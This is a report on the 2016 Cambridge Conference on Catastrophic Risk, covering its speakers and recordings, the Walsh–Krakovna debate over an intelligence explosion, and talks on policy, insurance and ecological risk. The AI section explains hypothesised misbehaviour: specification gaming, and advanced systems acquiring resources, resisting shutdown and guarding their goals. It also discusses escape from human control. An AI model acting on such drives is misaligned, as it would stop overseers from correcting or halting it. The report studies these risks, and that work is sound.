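# The First Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (Clare College, December 2016)

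## The conference, its speakers and its surviving recordings

The first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk took place at Clare College, Cambridge, from 12 to 14 December 2016. PreventionWeb's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016* lists its full title as "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?" The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organised the conference, which covered dangers that could seriously harm humanity as a whole or end it. Announcements, a list of speakers and at least ten recordings survive. No timetable has been found, so the order of the three days is partly inferred.

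### CSER and the risks it studies

Three people set up CSER in 2012, according to its *About us* page: Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In a talk published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, Tallinn described meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, in 2009. He came away thinking that Yudkowsky's main argument deserved a serious hearing, which almost nobody influential was giving it. Tallinn then met Price, who introduced him to Rees. Tallinn thought the argument lacked standing with people who judge a claim by who makes it, and that a centre with Cambridge's name and a distinguished advisory board could supply that. He liked to joke that CSER's main contribution had been an answer to the question "existential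 risks? says who?" When the University of Cambridge announced the centre, it quoted a similar wish to give these issues "prominence and academic respectability".

CSER's first postdoctoral researchers had started only in September 2015, fifteen months before the conference. Before the conference, CSER's public work had consisted largely of single lectures and seminars, many of which survive in the University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), a collection on the University's streaming service. These talks had already covered all three subjects of the 2016 conference. Marc Lipsitch spoke at CSER in January 2015 on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, Stuart Russell in May 2015 on the long-term future of AI, and Charles Kennel in February 2016 on measuring climate change by more than global temperature.

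A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for future development. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies could recover.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, told the journalist Richard Sergay, in an interview for a series on the Templeton World Charity Foundation's website, that an existential risk might wipe humanity out or might "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". An asteroid strike could do the first. For the second he suggested a nuclear war, or extreme climate change, that people survived but that left them struggling to rebuild civilisation. The older description of CSER on the University's streaming service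 counts only threats to the existence of the entire human species, which would give the loss of wild species, or a few degrees of warming, a weaker claim to a place on the programme. The word "catastrophic" in the conference's name avoids this difficulty because it covers disasters well short of extinction. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to the UK Parliament on CSER's behalf, later treated both kinds of risk as varieties of "extreme risk".

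Ó hÉigeartaigh also told Sergay that CSER concentrates on human-made dangers because natural disasters on a catastrophic scale are very rare, while human power over the planet is growing. He named nuclear war, climate change, biodiversity loss, biotechnology and AI. The 2016 conference covered all of these except nuclear war.

### The programme

The earliest surviving announcement seems to be from CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities research centre that housed CSER at the time. It starts with what Tallinn called the "xrisk ecosystem", the researchers and others, inside and outside universities, who were concerned about the hazards of powerful new technologies. This community had grown quickly over the previous five years, and CSER wanted to bring it together and ask where its efforts should go for the rest of the decade and after.

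Cambridge Global Food Security posted a second, apparently later version, which drops Tallinn's phrase. It instead describes separate communities (scientists and technologists in various fields, security and risk researchers, and specialists in governance) that still had much to learn from one another. The eventual list of speakers fits this version better. Judging by their positions, most of them were experts in fields other than existential risk, such as insurance, ecology, climate physics and science policy.

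Each day had one main subject. The organisers subtitled the artificial intelligence day "Creating a Community for Beneficial AI" (AI developed so that its effects are good and its dangers are managed). The environmental day, headed "Depreciation of Earth Systems", covered biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks. The bioengineering day was about recent cases and what they could teach about "building engagement between communities".

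The organisers asked the same three questions about every subject. What is the best current understanding of the risks and of ways to reduce them? What can people learn from earlier attempts to deal with those risks in universities, industry and government? What should the people working on them do next? This allowed comparison between fields of very different ages. Biologists had been arguing in public about dangerous experiments since the 1970s, while organised work on the risks of AI was only a few years old. CSER also planned several keynote talks to draw lessons from all the subjects.

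Besides inviting speakers, CSER asked graduate, early-career and mid-career researchers to submit abstracts on any of the three subjects for interdisciplinary sessions on the second day. Abstracts had to be at least 500 words long and were due by 18 October 2016, and applicants would hear the result by the end of that month. No list of the accepted papers has surfaced. The best surviving evidence of them is a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*. In their introduction to the issue, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that many of its papers began as presentations at the conference.

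The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the conference as part of a research programme named "Managing Extreme Technological Risk". The CRASSH announcement lists Templeton as the only supporter, while the Global Food Security version adds the Future of Life Institute as a co-sponsor. Neither announcement gives the amount of funding.

CSER names eleven speakers on its page about past conferences, with the posts they held at the time. Grouped by session, they were:

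- **Opening session:** Claire Craig, Director of Science Policy at the Royal Society; Rowan Douglas, head of the Capital, Science and Policy Practice at Willis Towers Watson, an insurance broker and advisory firm.
- **Artificial intelligence:** Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute; Toby Walsh, Professor of AI at the University of New South Wales.
- **Earth systems:** Peter Kareiva, Director of the Institute of the Environment and Sustainability at the University of California, Los Angeles; Tim Newbold of University College London's Centre for Biodiversity and Environment Research; Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford who held a Royal Society research professorship.
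- **Bioengineering:** Jo Husbands, Senior Project Director at the Board on Life Sciences of the US National Academies; Zabta Shinwari, Secretary General of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences and Professor and Chair of Biotechnology at Quaid-i-Azam University; Sam Weiss Evans, Research Fellow in the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard's Kennedy School; Piers Millett of the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington.

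CSER does not divide the names by session. Labels on the recordings show the session for most of them, but this report places Krakovna and Millett by their fields and their position in CSER's list. The list is also incomplete. It begins "Speakers included" and omits Ó hÉigeartaigh, who certainly spoke.

His talk is also the best evidence for the order of the days. The University's streaming service dates "Artificial Intelligence: Taking the long run seriously" to 12 December, the same day as the opening talks by Craig and Douglas. It dates Kareiva's talk to 13 December and those of Husbands and Evans to 14 December. The order was therefore almost certainly the opening session and AI on Monday, the environment and the contributed papers on Tuesday, and biology on Wednesday. A printed programme could still change the details, particularly for Walsh and Krakovna, for whom no source gives a date.

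### What survives on video

The University created its entries for the conference recordings on 3 January 2017, about three weeks after the meeting. CSER then published videos on its own website, with Kareiva's *Avoiding Species Extinction* (2017) appearing on 4 January and Walsh's *The Limits of AI* (2017) on 10 January. CSER's general notice of 11 January, *Videos from our 2016 Conference now online* (2017), listed the two opening talks and three on biology. One of those three, Shinwari's, is also in CSER's longer list of videos from all its events.

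Only two of the recordings have a known length. Evans's *Words Of Caution On Making Objects Of Security Concern* (2017) lasts 1 hour 26 minutes, which is long for a single conference talk, so the file may well include discussion. The University of Cambridge's *Session 2 Q&A* (2017) lasts just under 23 minutes, and its keywords are the names of Palmer, Newbold and Kareiva.

| Speaker | Title | Date | Length | Where held |
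|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig | Extreme risk management in the policy environment | 12 December | Not known | University of Cambridge streaming service |
| Douglas | Opening Session Part 2 | 12 December | Not known | University of Cambridge streaming service |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Artificial Intelligence: Taking the long run seriously | 12 December | Not known | University of Cambridge streaming service |
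| Speakers not named | Session 1 Q&A | 12 December | Not known | University of Cambridge streaming service |
| Walsh | The Limits of AI | Probably 12 December | Not known | CSER website |
| Kareiva | Avoiding Species Extinction | 13 December | Not known | University streaming service; CSER website |
| Palmer, Newbold, Kareiva | Session 2 Q&A | 13 December | 22 min 44 s | University of Cambridge streaming service |
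| Husbands | Competing Catastrophes: Lessons from Efforts to Mitigate the Risks of "Dual Use" Research | 14 December | Not known | University of Cambridge streaming service |
| Evans | Words Of Caution On Making Objects Of Security Concern | 14 December | 1 h 26 min | University streaming service |
| Shinwari | Young Researchers & Responsible Conduct of Science: Successes and failures | Probably 14 December | Not known | CSER website |

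("Dual-use" research, in Husbands's title, is research done for benefit whose results someone could also misapply to cause harm.)

Of the ten recordings, Evans's talk and the question session of 13 December are the most likely to still play. Both have pages with links to watch or download the video in several sizes, or to get the audio alone. The other six on the University's service are listed with viewing figures, so they probably play too. The recordings of Walsh and Shinwari have entries on CSER's site, but it is unclear whether the videos still work. No transcript of any of the ten has been found, so anyone who wants to know what a speaker argued has to watch the video or rely on the title and the speaker's other publications.

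Few people seem to have watched the recordings. In the stored copy of the University's collection, the seven conference recordings listed have 758 views in total, and Evans's talk has the most, with 180. Russell's 2015 lecture on AI has 1,158. These figures exclude any views on CSER's own site or on YouTube.

That leaves four of CSER's eleven named speakers without a known recording of their talks: Krakovna, Newbold, Palmer and Millett. Newbold and Palmer should at least be audible in the question session. The four talks may still have been filmed, since the first page of the University's collection shows only 20 of its 29 items. The conference recordings on that page are in alphabetical order by first name, from Claire Craig to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the last on the page. If the order continues, any talks by Tim Newbold, Tim Palmer, Toby Walsh, Victoria Krakovna and Zabta Shinwari would be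 among the remaining nine items. Piers Millett's talk would have appeared between Peter Kareiva's and Rowan Douglas's, but it is not there, so it is less likely to be found than the other three, at least in this collection. The University also keeps a separate collection under the conference's own title, and the question session of 13 December appears only there.

Stored copies of CSER's notice of 11 January 2017 have a heading "Artificial Intelligence" with nothing beneath it. It is more likely that the links dropped out when the page was copied than that CSER never posted any talks on the subject, since Walsh's video had gone up on CSER's site the day before and Ó hÉigeartaigh's was already on the University's service. The notice also has no environmental heading, although Kareiva's talk had been on CSER's site for a week, so a talk's absence from the notice is weak evidence that it had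 not been posted.

The other place to look for a recording of Krakovna's talk is CSER's YouTube channel. When CSER posted Murray Shanahan's February 2015 seminar, it said the channel had videos from all its events. That was well before the conference, so the talk may or may not be there.

### Later conferences

CSER made the conference a biennial event. The 2018 meeting built on recommendations from the first and addressed problems that had since arisen in the research. The theme in 2020 was Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century*, with Rees as keynote speaker; Parkinson (2020), in *Science governance*, dates his own talk there to 19 November. The 2022 conference dealt with future risks, real catastrophes and effective global responses. CSER's *CCCR 2022 booklet* (2022) lists problems common to many global risks, including how to study very unlikely events that would do great damage. CSER's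 website lists a conference for 2024. Another would have been due in 2026, but no announcement has been found.

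## The talks on artificial intelligence

The organisers headed the AI day "Creating a Community for Beneficial AI", which suggests they thought such a community did not quite exist yet. What community there was was young. Krakovna's *AI risk*, an early set of slides, describes a grants programme that the Future of Life Institute announced in January 2015 with a pledge of $10 million from Elon Musk. The programme received about 300 applications for some $100 million in total, and 37 teams received grants that July. Far more people already wanted to do the work than the money could support. A community also needed regular conversation between the people who built AI systems and the people who worried about them, and a conference could help with that. MIRI, a non-profit institute in California that works on the safety of advanced AI, noted in its newsletter that its staff had attended.

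The two speakers CSER names for this subject, Toby Walsh and Victoria Krakovna, had published rather different views. Walsh doubted that AI would ever undergo runaway self-improvement. Krakovna thought AI could threaten humanity's survival with or without it. There is no transcript or summary of either talk, so the positions given here come from what each published separately, mostly around that time, and not from what they said at Clare College. Walsh's title, "The Limits of AI", would suit the paper on the singularity that he had presented in Phoenix ten months earlier, but he may equally have talked about the limits of the systems of the day. Nobody seems to have recorded the title of Krakovna's talk.

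### Walsh's arguments against a singularity

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that machines able to improve themselves will set off runaway technological growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh described it more precisely as a machine becoming intelligent enough to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He expected machines to overtake people in 30 or 40 years, roughly between 2046 and 2056, but he doubted the runaway growth, which many writers call an "intelligence explosion".

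Walsh began with two mathematical quibbles. The first was that the "singularity" most people predict is not one in the mathematical sense. They predict exponential growth, such as 2^t, which is finite at every moment. By contrast, the function 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity at t = 1, where it has no finite value; it reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The second was that growth in intelligence can look explosive or steady depending on the scale. If a machine's intelligence doubles every year, the logarithm of its intelligence rises by the same amount every year, so the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh supposed that some reasonable scale exists, but anyone testing for an explosion with real data has to choose one.

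He then gave six arguments. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Yampolskiy had made much the same arguments in 2015 but leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen. Some of the better replies are older. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries on his article about intelligence explosions, had already dealt with similar objections from other critics.

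Walsh called his first argument the "fast thinking dog". Defenders of a singularity often point out that silicon is faster than brain tissue, and that its advantage doubles every two years or so. Walsh replied that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as speed, so he concluded that faster hardware would not be enough. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has done the experiment and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn a decent game. Chalmers has a stronger reply because he starts with a mind that can already do the work. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. That is a speed-up of about 160 million times, before counting the size of the team, and it would put the being far beyond any human even if its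 way of thinking were no better. The Manhattan Project also had to build factories and test a bomb, however, and faster thinking would have sped up that work much less. Walsh's example shows that speed cannot supply a missing ability, but it does not show much about speeding up a mind that is already good at research.

Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is against treating human-level intelligence as the tipping point for runaway growth, as many accounts do. He argued that human intelligence is a range on a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and asked whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one. Since Copernicus and Darwin had both shown people to be less special than they thought, he saw no reason for growth to take off at the human level, though he allowed that there might be a tipping point elsewhere. Yampolskiy defends the human level with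 the Church–Turing thesis, on which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. This does not help much, since a cheap home computer with enough memory is universal too. The mathematician I. J. Good gave a better reason in 1965. People design AI, so a machine that surpasses them at this will be a better designer than its own designers. Walsh answered that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine. But he expected them to build a superhuman machine within decades, so his remaining claim is only that such a machine might still not be good enough to start runaway growth.

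The "meta-intelligence" argument, which Walsh counted among his strongest, supports that claim. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had brought big advances in recognising speech and images by 2016, mostly through more data and larger networks. These advances had not improved deep learning itself; people had done that, with difficulty. Similarly, people can learn a new skill fairly easily, but average IQ has risen only slowly over a century. An AI could therefore match people at many tasks and still be unable to improve its own learning algorithm.

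Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. This is right, and a speech recogniser was not a fair test of it. But being better than people at AI research does not guarantee that large improvements are possible, and Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably the strongest of the six objections. Chalmers says a teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised the same doubt by asking why, if a "superteacher" could train still better teachers, there has been no teaching explosion. One answer is that a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better. Defenders of an intelligence explosion have to show that designing AI is different.

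Walsh used the argument from diminishing returns to show that endless self-improvement need not lead to unlimited intelligence. If a system starts with an intelligence of 1, its first redesign adds 0.5, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 and so on. It keeps improving but never reaches 2.

The ceiling of 2 depends on two assumptions, the size of the first gain and the rate at which later gains shrink. If the first round adds g and each later round adds r times the previous gain, with r less than 1, the total approaches 1 + g/(1 − r). Walsh's example sets both g and r at 0.5. If each gain is instead 90% of the last, the ceiling is 6, and at 99% it is 51. Growth to 51 times a system's starting intelligence would look like an explosion, even though it had a limit. The example proves that a ceiling is possible, but its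 height is an empirical matter.

Gains can also shrink while their total grows without limit. Yampolskiy points to the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which eventually exceeds every number, but extremely slowly. The total passes 2 at the fourth term but does not pass 10 until the 12,367th. Growth like this would not be an explosion unless each round also took much less time than the last. Chalmers rules out Walsh's kind of case by definition. In his argument, every generation must beat the previous one by at least some fixed amount δ, so n generations add at least nδ. He supports this with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase of δ in a system's intelligence brings an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He admits that he has no conclusive proof and that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on this thesis.

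Walsh added that the problems might get harder as fast as the machines got better, which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". In that case even exponential improvement in AI might produce only modest progress.

The last two arguments are about limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and some pairs of physical quantities cannot both be known with full accuracy. Complex systems may also have limits, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships a person can apparently maintain. Walsh inferred that machine intelligence might have a limit too. He saw little reason to assume that this limit is far above the human level, but granted that there is no reason to think people are close to it. Chalmers would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what is possible, and his view seems the more natural guess.

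Walsh's argument from computational complexity was that even a superhuman machine could not solve some kinds of problem well. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve every case, and others quickly become impractical to solve as they grow. Checking every possible order of 21 items, for example, takes 21 times as much work as checking every order of 20. Walsh was right about this, but Chalmers had pointed out, against another critic, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class. A machine could therefore be much more intelligent than people without solving any undecidable problem. Arguments about limits bear on where growth in intelligence would end, but whether it would run away first depends more on meta-intelligence and diminishing returns.

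### Krakovna's case for concern without a singularity

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Krakovna called an intelligence explosion relatively likely but not inevitable. Her main claim was that she would expect general AI, meaning AI able to do most tasks that people can, to be an existential risk even if she knew that an explosion was impossible. This claim could be true even if all six of Walsh's arguments were correct. She found it unfortunate that sceptics so often dismissed the explosion and then considered the whole subject closed.

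Krakovna's slides are undated, but they mention the grants of July 2015 and a possible second round in 2017, so they probably come from the year and a half before the conference. She summed up the danger as "competence, not malice", meaning that an AI system can do great harm just by being very good at pursuing a goal that differs from what people wanted.

Designers can end up with such a goal by leaving something out. Krakovna used the example of asking a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no value placed on speed limits or pedestrians. Running a red light to save a second counts as an improvement by that measure, and a capable optimiser will find every such improvement. Anything the goal omits may get pushed to an extreme. She also cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) had to produce an oscillator on a circuit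 board. It instead produced a crude radio that picked up the required signal from nearby computers. That was harmless, but the designers of a more powerful and less transparent system might not notice the trick in time.

A second part of her case applies to almost any goal, because more computers, money or energy would make it easier to achieve. A system will usually fail to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or changes that goal. A sufficiently advanced system would therefore tend to acquire resources, avoid being shut down and protect its goals, as a means to achieving whatever goals it had. Understanding what people really want would not be enough to make the system pursue it, just as people who know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar to keep them fed still eat sweets.

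Krakovna doubted that there would be enough time to notice and correct problems even without an intelligence explosion. Universities and governments respond slowly, and might not keep up with an AI that took months or years to reach or pass human level. Companies and states would have strong reasons to keep making their systems more powerful, and researchers might skip inconvenient precautions such as keeping a system off the internet. Walsh's forecast of 30 or 40 years allows more time, but this would help only if people used it to find and correct problems.

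Some researchers were already using it. Two weeks after the conference, Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out about eight papers of long-term interest from that year's machine-learning meetings. Most were about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's values from their behaviour, and she wanted to see more variety. Others dealt with off switches, including one that formalised what it would mean to give a system an incentive to obey a shutdown signal.

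The evidence for Krakovna's case was uneven. Misspecified goals had already caused trouble in small experiments, but the argument that AI systems would seek resources and self-preservation was mostly theoretical and concerned systems that did not exist. She later drew much the same distinction in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. She considered the evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals to be strong, with more than 70 examples, and the evidence that they seek power to be quite uncertain. She also doubted that the theoretical arguments settled whether AI systems would pursue goals consistently. She put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. The interview is undated, but AI Impacts lists her employer as Google DeepMind, a name used since April 2023, so her remarks about the evidence concern systems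 from 2023 or later and may already be out of date.

### Asilomar and the competition for attention

The next large step in building the community was the Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar, California, a month after Cambridge. According to CSER, all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels there. The participants drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI, which more than 1,500 people soon signed. Walsh also took part, and *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017) quotes him as seeing "a real community starting to build". He signed the principles, although he thought 23 were too many and that several applied to any powerful technology.

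One of Walsh's objections to the wording was quite close to Krakovna's view. The principle on value alignment, the matching of an AI system's goals to human values, covered only "highly autonomous" systems. Walsh told Conn that he would strike out "highly" because the problem already existed. He cited Tay, a chatbot that had not shared its community's values about racism and sexism, and a program whose sentencing recommendations discriminated against black people. His argument did not depend on the singularity. He thought that more intelligent systems would amplify such problems, but that solutions for simple systems might become components of solutions for later ones.

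Aicardi and colleagues thought that speculation about general AI was diverting attention from these nearer problems. Their paper, on the ethics of a large European research programme called the Human Brain Project, appeared in the *Futures* special issue. As Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote them, they considered the growing speculation "somewhat premature" and the social and ethical issues with specialised AI more pressing. They described the singularity as the point where machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Walsh expected that to happen, so their scepticism went further than his, or at least had a different target.

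Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that too much attention to some risks can lead people to overlook others, but they denied that attention has to be zero-sum. Work on near-term technology can build habits of public deliberation and bring in the right expertise, which should also help with longer-term dangers. Chalmers had already offered rough numbers, arguing that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

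This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop all research on general AI, but a weaker one when a fixed sum has to be divided among projects. The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme received about ten dollars in requests for every dollar pledged, so funding one project left less for others.

### The disagreement in late 2026

Walsh's statement that deep learning had not improved itself was accurate in 2016, but this has since changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) on 29 November. He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the systems that succeed them. According to the meta-intelligence argument, this ability might not come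 with skill at ordinary tasks, but to a considerable degree it has.

Kavukcuoglu's remark does not establish that there is a runaway. He was partly explaining why Gemini models now appear more often, and a lab can release models more often without improving them any faster. He is also an executive judging his own company.

AI could even be responsible for much of the recent progress without the pace increasing, if further progress is getting harder and AI's help goes into maintaining that pace. The complexity brake would have roughly this effect. Walsh's quibble about scales would also apply to any measurement of the pace. A steady rise on an ordinary scale is linear growth, but on a logarithmic scale it is exponential growth, the kind he doubted.

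Even if AI has only maintained the old pace so far, it could bring a faster one later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Adding human researchers brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others. Tasks that resist automation also slow progress. If machines did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish ten times sooner, and better machines could not shorten it further. The speed-up would therefore stay small while people remained involved in most tasks and grow sharply as the last of them dropped out. The paper's evidence, which it calls "preliminary and sometimes mixed", suggests that the loop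 could overcome these frictions.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics of this view who still expect diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints to prevent a rapid escape from human control. The most useful evidence would be records from inside several leading labs showing how the pace of progress changes as humans do a smaller share of the work. The September paper makes access to such information its first priority for policymakers.

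In Taiwan, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reported from the same interview that Google still aims to be the first to build general AI, and that Kavukcuoglu does not intend to remove human oversight completely, in case systems more capable than people get out of control. That danger would exist even if progress continued at a steady rate, so Krakovna's concern does not depend on the result.

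## The talks on government, ecosystems and biology

The speakers on government, ecosystems and biology came from fields that had dealt for decades with floods, accidents and risky experiments, so they could describe what people had already tried, while the speakers on AI had to argue about machines that nobody had yet built. Craig, Kareiva and Husbands turned their talks into papers for the *Futures* special issue. The papers are good evidence of their views, but the three had about a year to revise them, and some examples date from after the conference. For Douglas, Evans and Shinwari, the closest evidence is what each wrote or said elsewhere, mostly in 2016.

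### Craig and Douglas on managing ordinary risks

Craig based her essay on about 15 years of work in British central government and did not present it as research. She was also familiar with existential risk. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention that the chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014, which she produced with Mark Walport, had a chapter on the subject.

She begins her essay by observing that policy-makers will view extreme risks through their experience of ordinary ones, so researchers should know how governments handle ordinary risks. Officials had learned from civil emergencies to fit an assessment to its purpose and to avoid groupthink, in which members of a group stop challenging each other. They had also learned not to leave the discussion to one discipline. Discussing a reactor accident, for example, requires people who understand weather and medicine as well as reactors.

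Craig drew on the British response to the March 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan. Governments with citizens in Japan had to advise them before anyone knew how bad the accident would become. Craig argued that in such cases politicians worry about failing to act when they should have, while scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that turns out to be weak.

Both can be right. Suppose that moving people out of an area does 1 unit of harm, and that leaving them there during a serious release of radiation does 100. Moving them is then worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance of a release is above 1%. But a scientist who published findings with a 1% chance of being true would soon lose credibility. An adviser therefore has to report how likely the danger is and let the people responsible for the consequences decide how likely it must be before they act. This is partly why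 Craig stressed the choice of language so strongly.

She suggested using pictures, stories about possible futures and even games to make a risk more concrete when nobody can estimate its probability. She also warned that doing nothing has its own risks, and that early choices about a technology can limit later ones.

The title of Douglas's talk does not indicate what he covered. Ten months earlier, he had spoken at another Cambridge meeting, summarised in the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment's *Risk, Resilience and Response* (2016). He said there that reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, had gone from relative ruin to relative resilience because of better use of capital, scientific models of catastrophes and changes in public policy. He said the industry now prepared for a one-in-200-year loss, and he wanted science, finance, law and public policy to share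 a similar framework for other risks.

A one-in-200-year loss is one so large that the chance of reaching it in any given year is 1/200, or 0.5%. The chance of avoiding such a loss is 0.995 in one year and 0.995^10, or about 0.951, over ten years, so the chance of at least one in a decade is about 4.9%. Over a century it is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39.4%. New Zealand had raised its insurance standard to one in 1,000 years, which lowers these figures to about 1% and 9.5%.

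Such a standard appeals to people who study extreme risks because it obliges organisations to work out what could ruin them and to hold money against it. Participants at the forum also noted that insurers try to put a value on any risk, "guessing rather than ignoring if necessary". But they worried that a one-in-200 rule could overlook the larger, rarer events that CSER studies. Insurance also spreads a loss among people who did not suffer it, and after a planetary catastrophe there might be few such people left to pay.

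### Kareiva and Carranza on ecological ignorance

The calculation above assumes that the chance stays the same every year. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza give an example of a chance that has risen. Floods as high as the one Hurricane Sandy brought to New York City came about once every 500 years in the 18th century. They now come about once every 25 years and, according to one projection, will come once every five years by 2050. At these rates, the chance of at least one such flood in a decade is 2%, 34% and 89% respectively. Few residents would notice the change from experience, because even now they might see only two or three such floods in a lifetime.

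When CSER reposted part of a news article about Kareiva and Carranza's paper, Micu's *Ignorance is more deadly than evil, despite what blockbusters show* (2018), it said the paper draws on Kareiva's conference talk, "Avoiding Species Extinction". Kareiva and Carranza examined whether crossing each of the "planetary boundaries", a set of proposed limits on human disturbance of the Earth, could end civilisation.

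| Environmental change | Could it become existential? | Kareiva and Carranza's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | It feeds on itself, and the harm arrives long after the emissions |
| Disruption of fresh water | Yes | People cannot live without it, and climate change worsens both drought and flooding |
| Ocean acidification | Yes | It threatens food from the sea and the reefs that shield coasts from storms |
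| Loss of species | Unlikely | Nobody has described a convincing way for it to end civilisation |
| Excess nitrogen and phosphorus | Unlikely | The damage is serious but local |
| Conversion of land to farming | Unlikely | The only clear route to disaster is through loss of species |
| Chemical pollution and airborne particles | Unlikely | People notice the harm quickly, so governments act |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Unlikely | An international treaty is reversing it |

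Kareiva and Carranza called extinctions "ethical and spiritual losses", but perhaps not an existential risk, and they expected most conservation scientists to flinch at this conclusion. They accepted that the world might lose as many as half of its species. But they argued that the number of species in a given place often holds steady because newcomers replace those that disappear, and that the experiments linking fewer species to poorer plant growth are small.

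This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, where they argue that the greatest environmental danger is ignorance of how ecosystems behave. If scientists understand ecosystems that poorly, their failure to think of a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. Newbold, a biodiversity researcher, and Palmer, a climate physicist, had the expertise to question Kareiva about this, and the three shared a question session, which the University of Cambridge recorded. But no written account of either man's talk has surfaced, so their arguments at the conference remain unknown.

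Kareiva and Carranza also use "existential" loosely, to mean the end of civilisation as we know it, "either regionally or globally". Their historical cases, such as the drought blamed for the collapse of Anasazi pueblo culture in the American Southwest, are regional. By CSER's definition, even a worldwide collapse would be existential only if humanity could never recover.

Their main argument concerns positive feedback, in which a change causes more of itself. Past environmental problems mostly lacked it. A food shortage does not make people eat more, and the London fog of 1952, which killed 12,000 people, led Britain to control air pollution. Warming, by contrast, makes soils release carbon and melts snow and ice, which exposes darker ground that absorbs more heat. The harm also arrives slowly, so it creates little urgency. In 2016, 70% of Americans believed that global warming was happening,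 but only 40% thought it would harm them.

Positive feedback does not always cause runaway warming, however. Suppose that one degree of warming causes a further f degrees, which cause f times as much again, and so on. If f is less than 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − f) degrees, by the same kind of sum as in Walsh's example of diminishing returns. For illustration, one degree becomes about 1.7 if f is 0.4, and 5 if a second feedback of the same size raises f to 0.8. The warming grows without limit only if f reaches 1. Kareiva and Carranza's long list of feedbacks is a good reason to expect amplification and large uncertainty, but a list cannot show how close f is to 1. They conclude only that runaway change is "a serious possibility".

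Their other concern is what the ecologist Robert Paine called a "double whammy", two stresses that do far more damage together than either would alone. In India in 2012, a heat wave raised the demand for irrigation and air conditioning until the electricity grid failed, leaving more than 600 million people without power. A planner who gives a severe heat wave and a grid failure a 1% chance each per year, and treats them as unrelated, will expect both in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if a heat wave makes a grid failure 50% likely, the two will coincide about once in 200 years, often enough that an insurer has to plan for it.

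Kareiva cannot have used their most vivid example, the evacuation below California's Oroville Dam, at Clare College, because it happened two months later. In February 2017, record rain after a five-year drought damaged the dam's spillways, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes. More than 85% of large American dams would be over 50 years old by 2020, and their designers had planned for gentler rainfall.

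Kareiva and Carranza complain that popular films blame environmental disasters on greed or a flawed society, and never on ignorance of ecosystems. But ignorance only partly explains their own examples. Engineers knew that the dams were old, and climate scientists expected heavier rain. The problem was partly that nobody had the job of putting the two together, and partly that the will to pay for repairs was lacking. Craig's work on how advice reaches ministers is at least as relevant to these problems as better ecology is.

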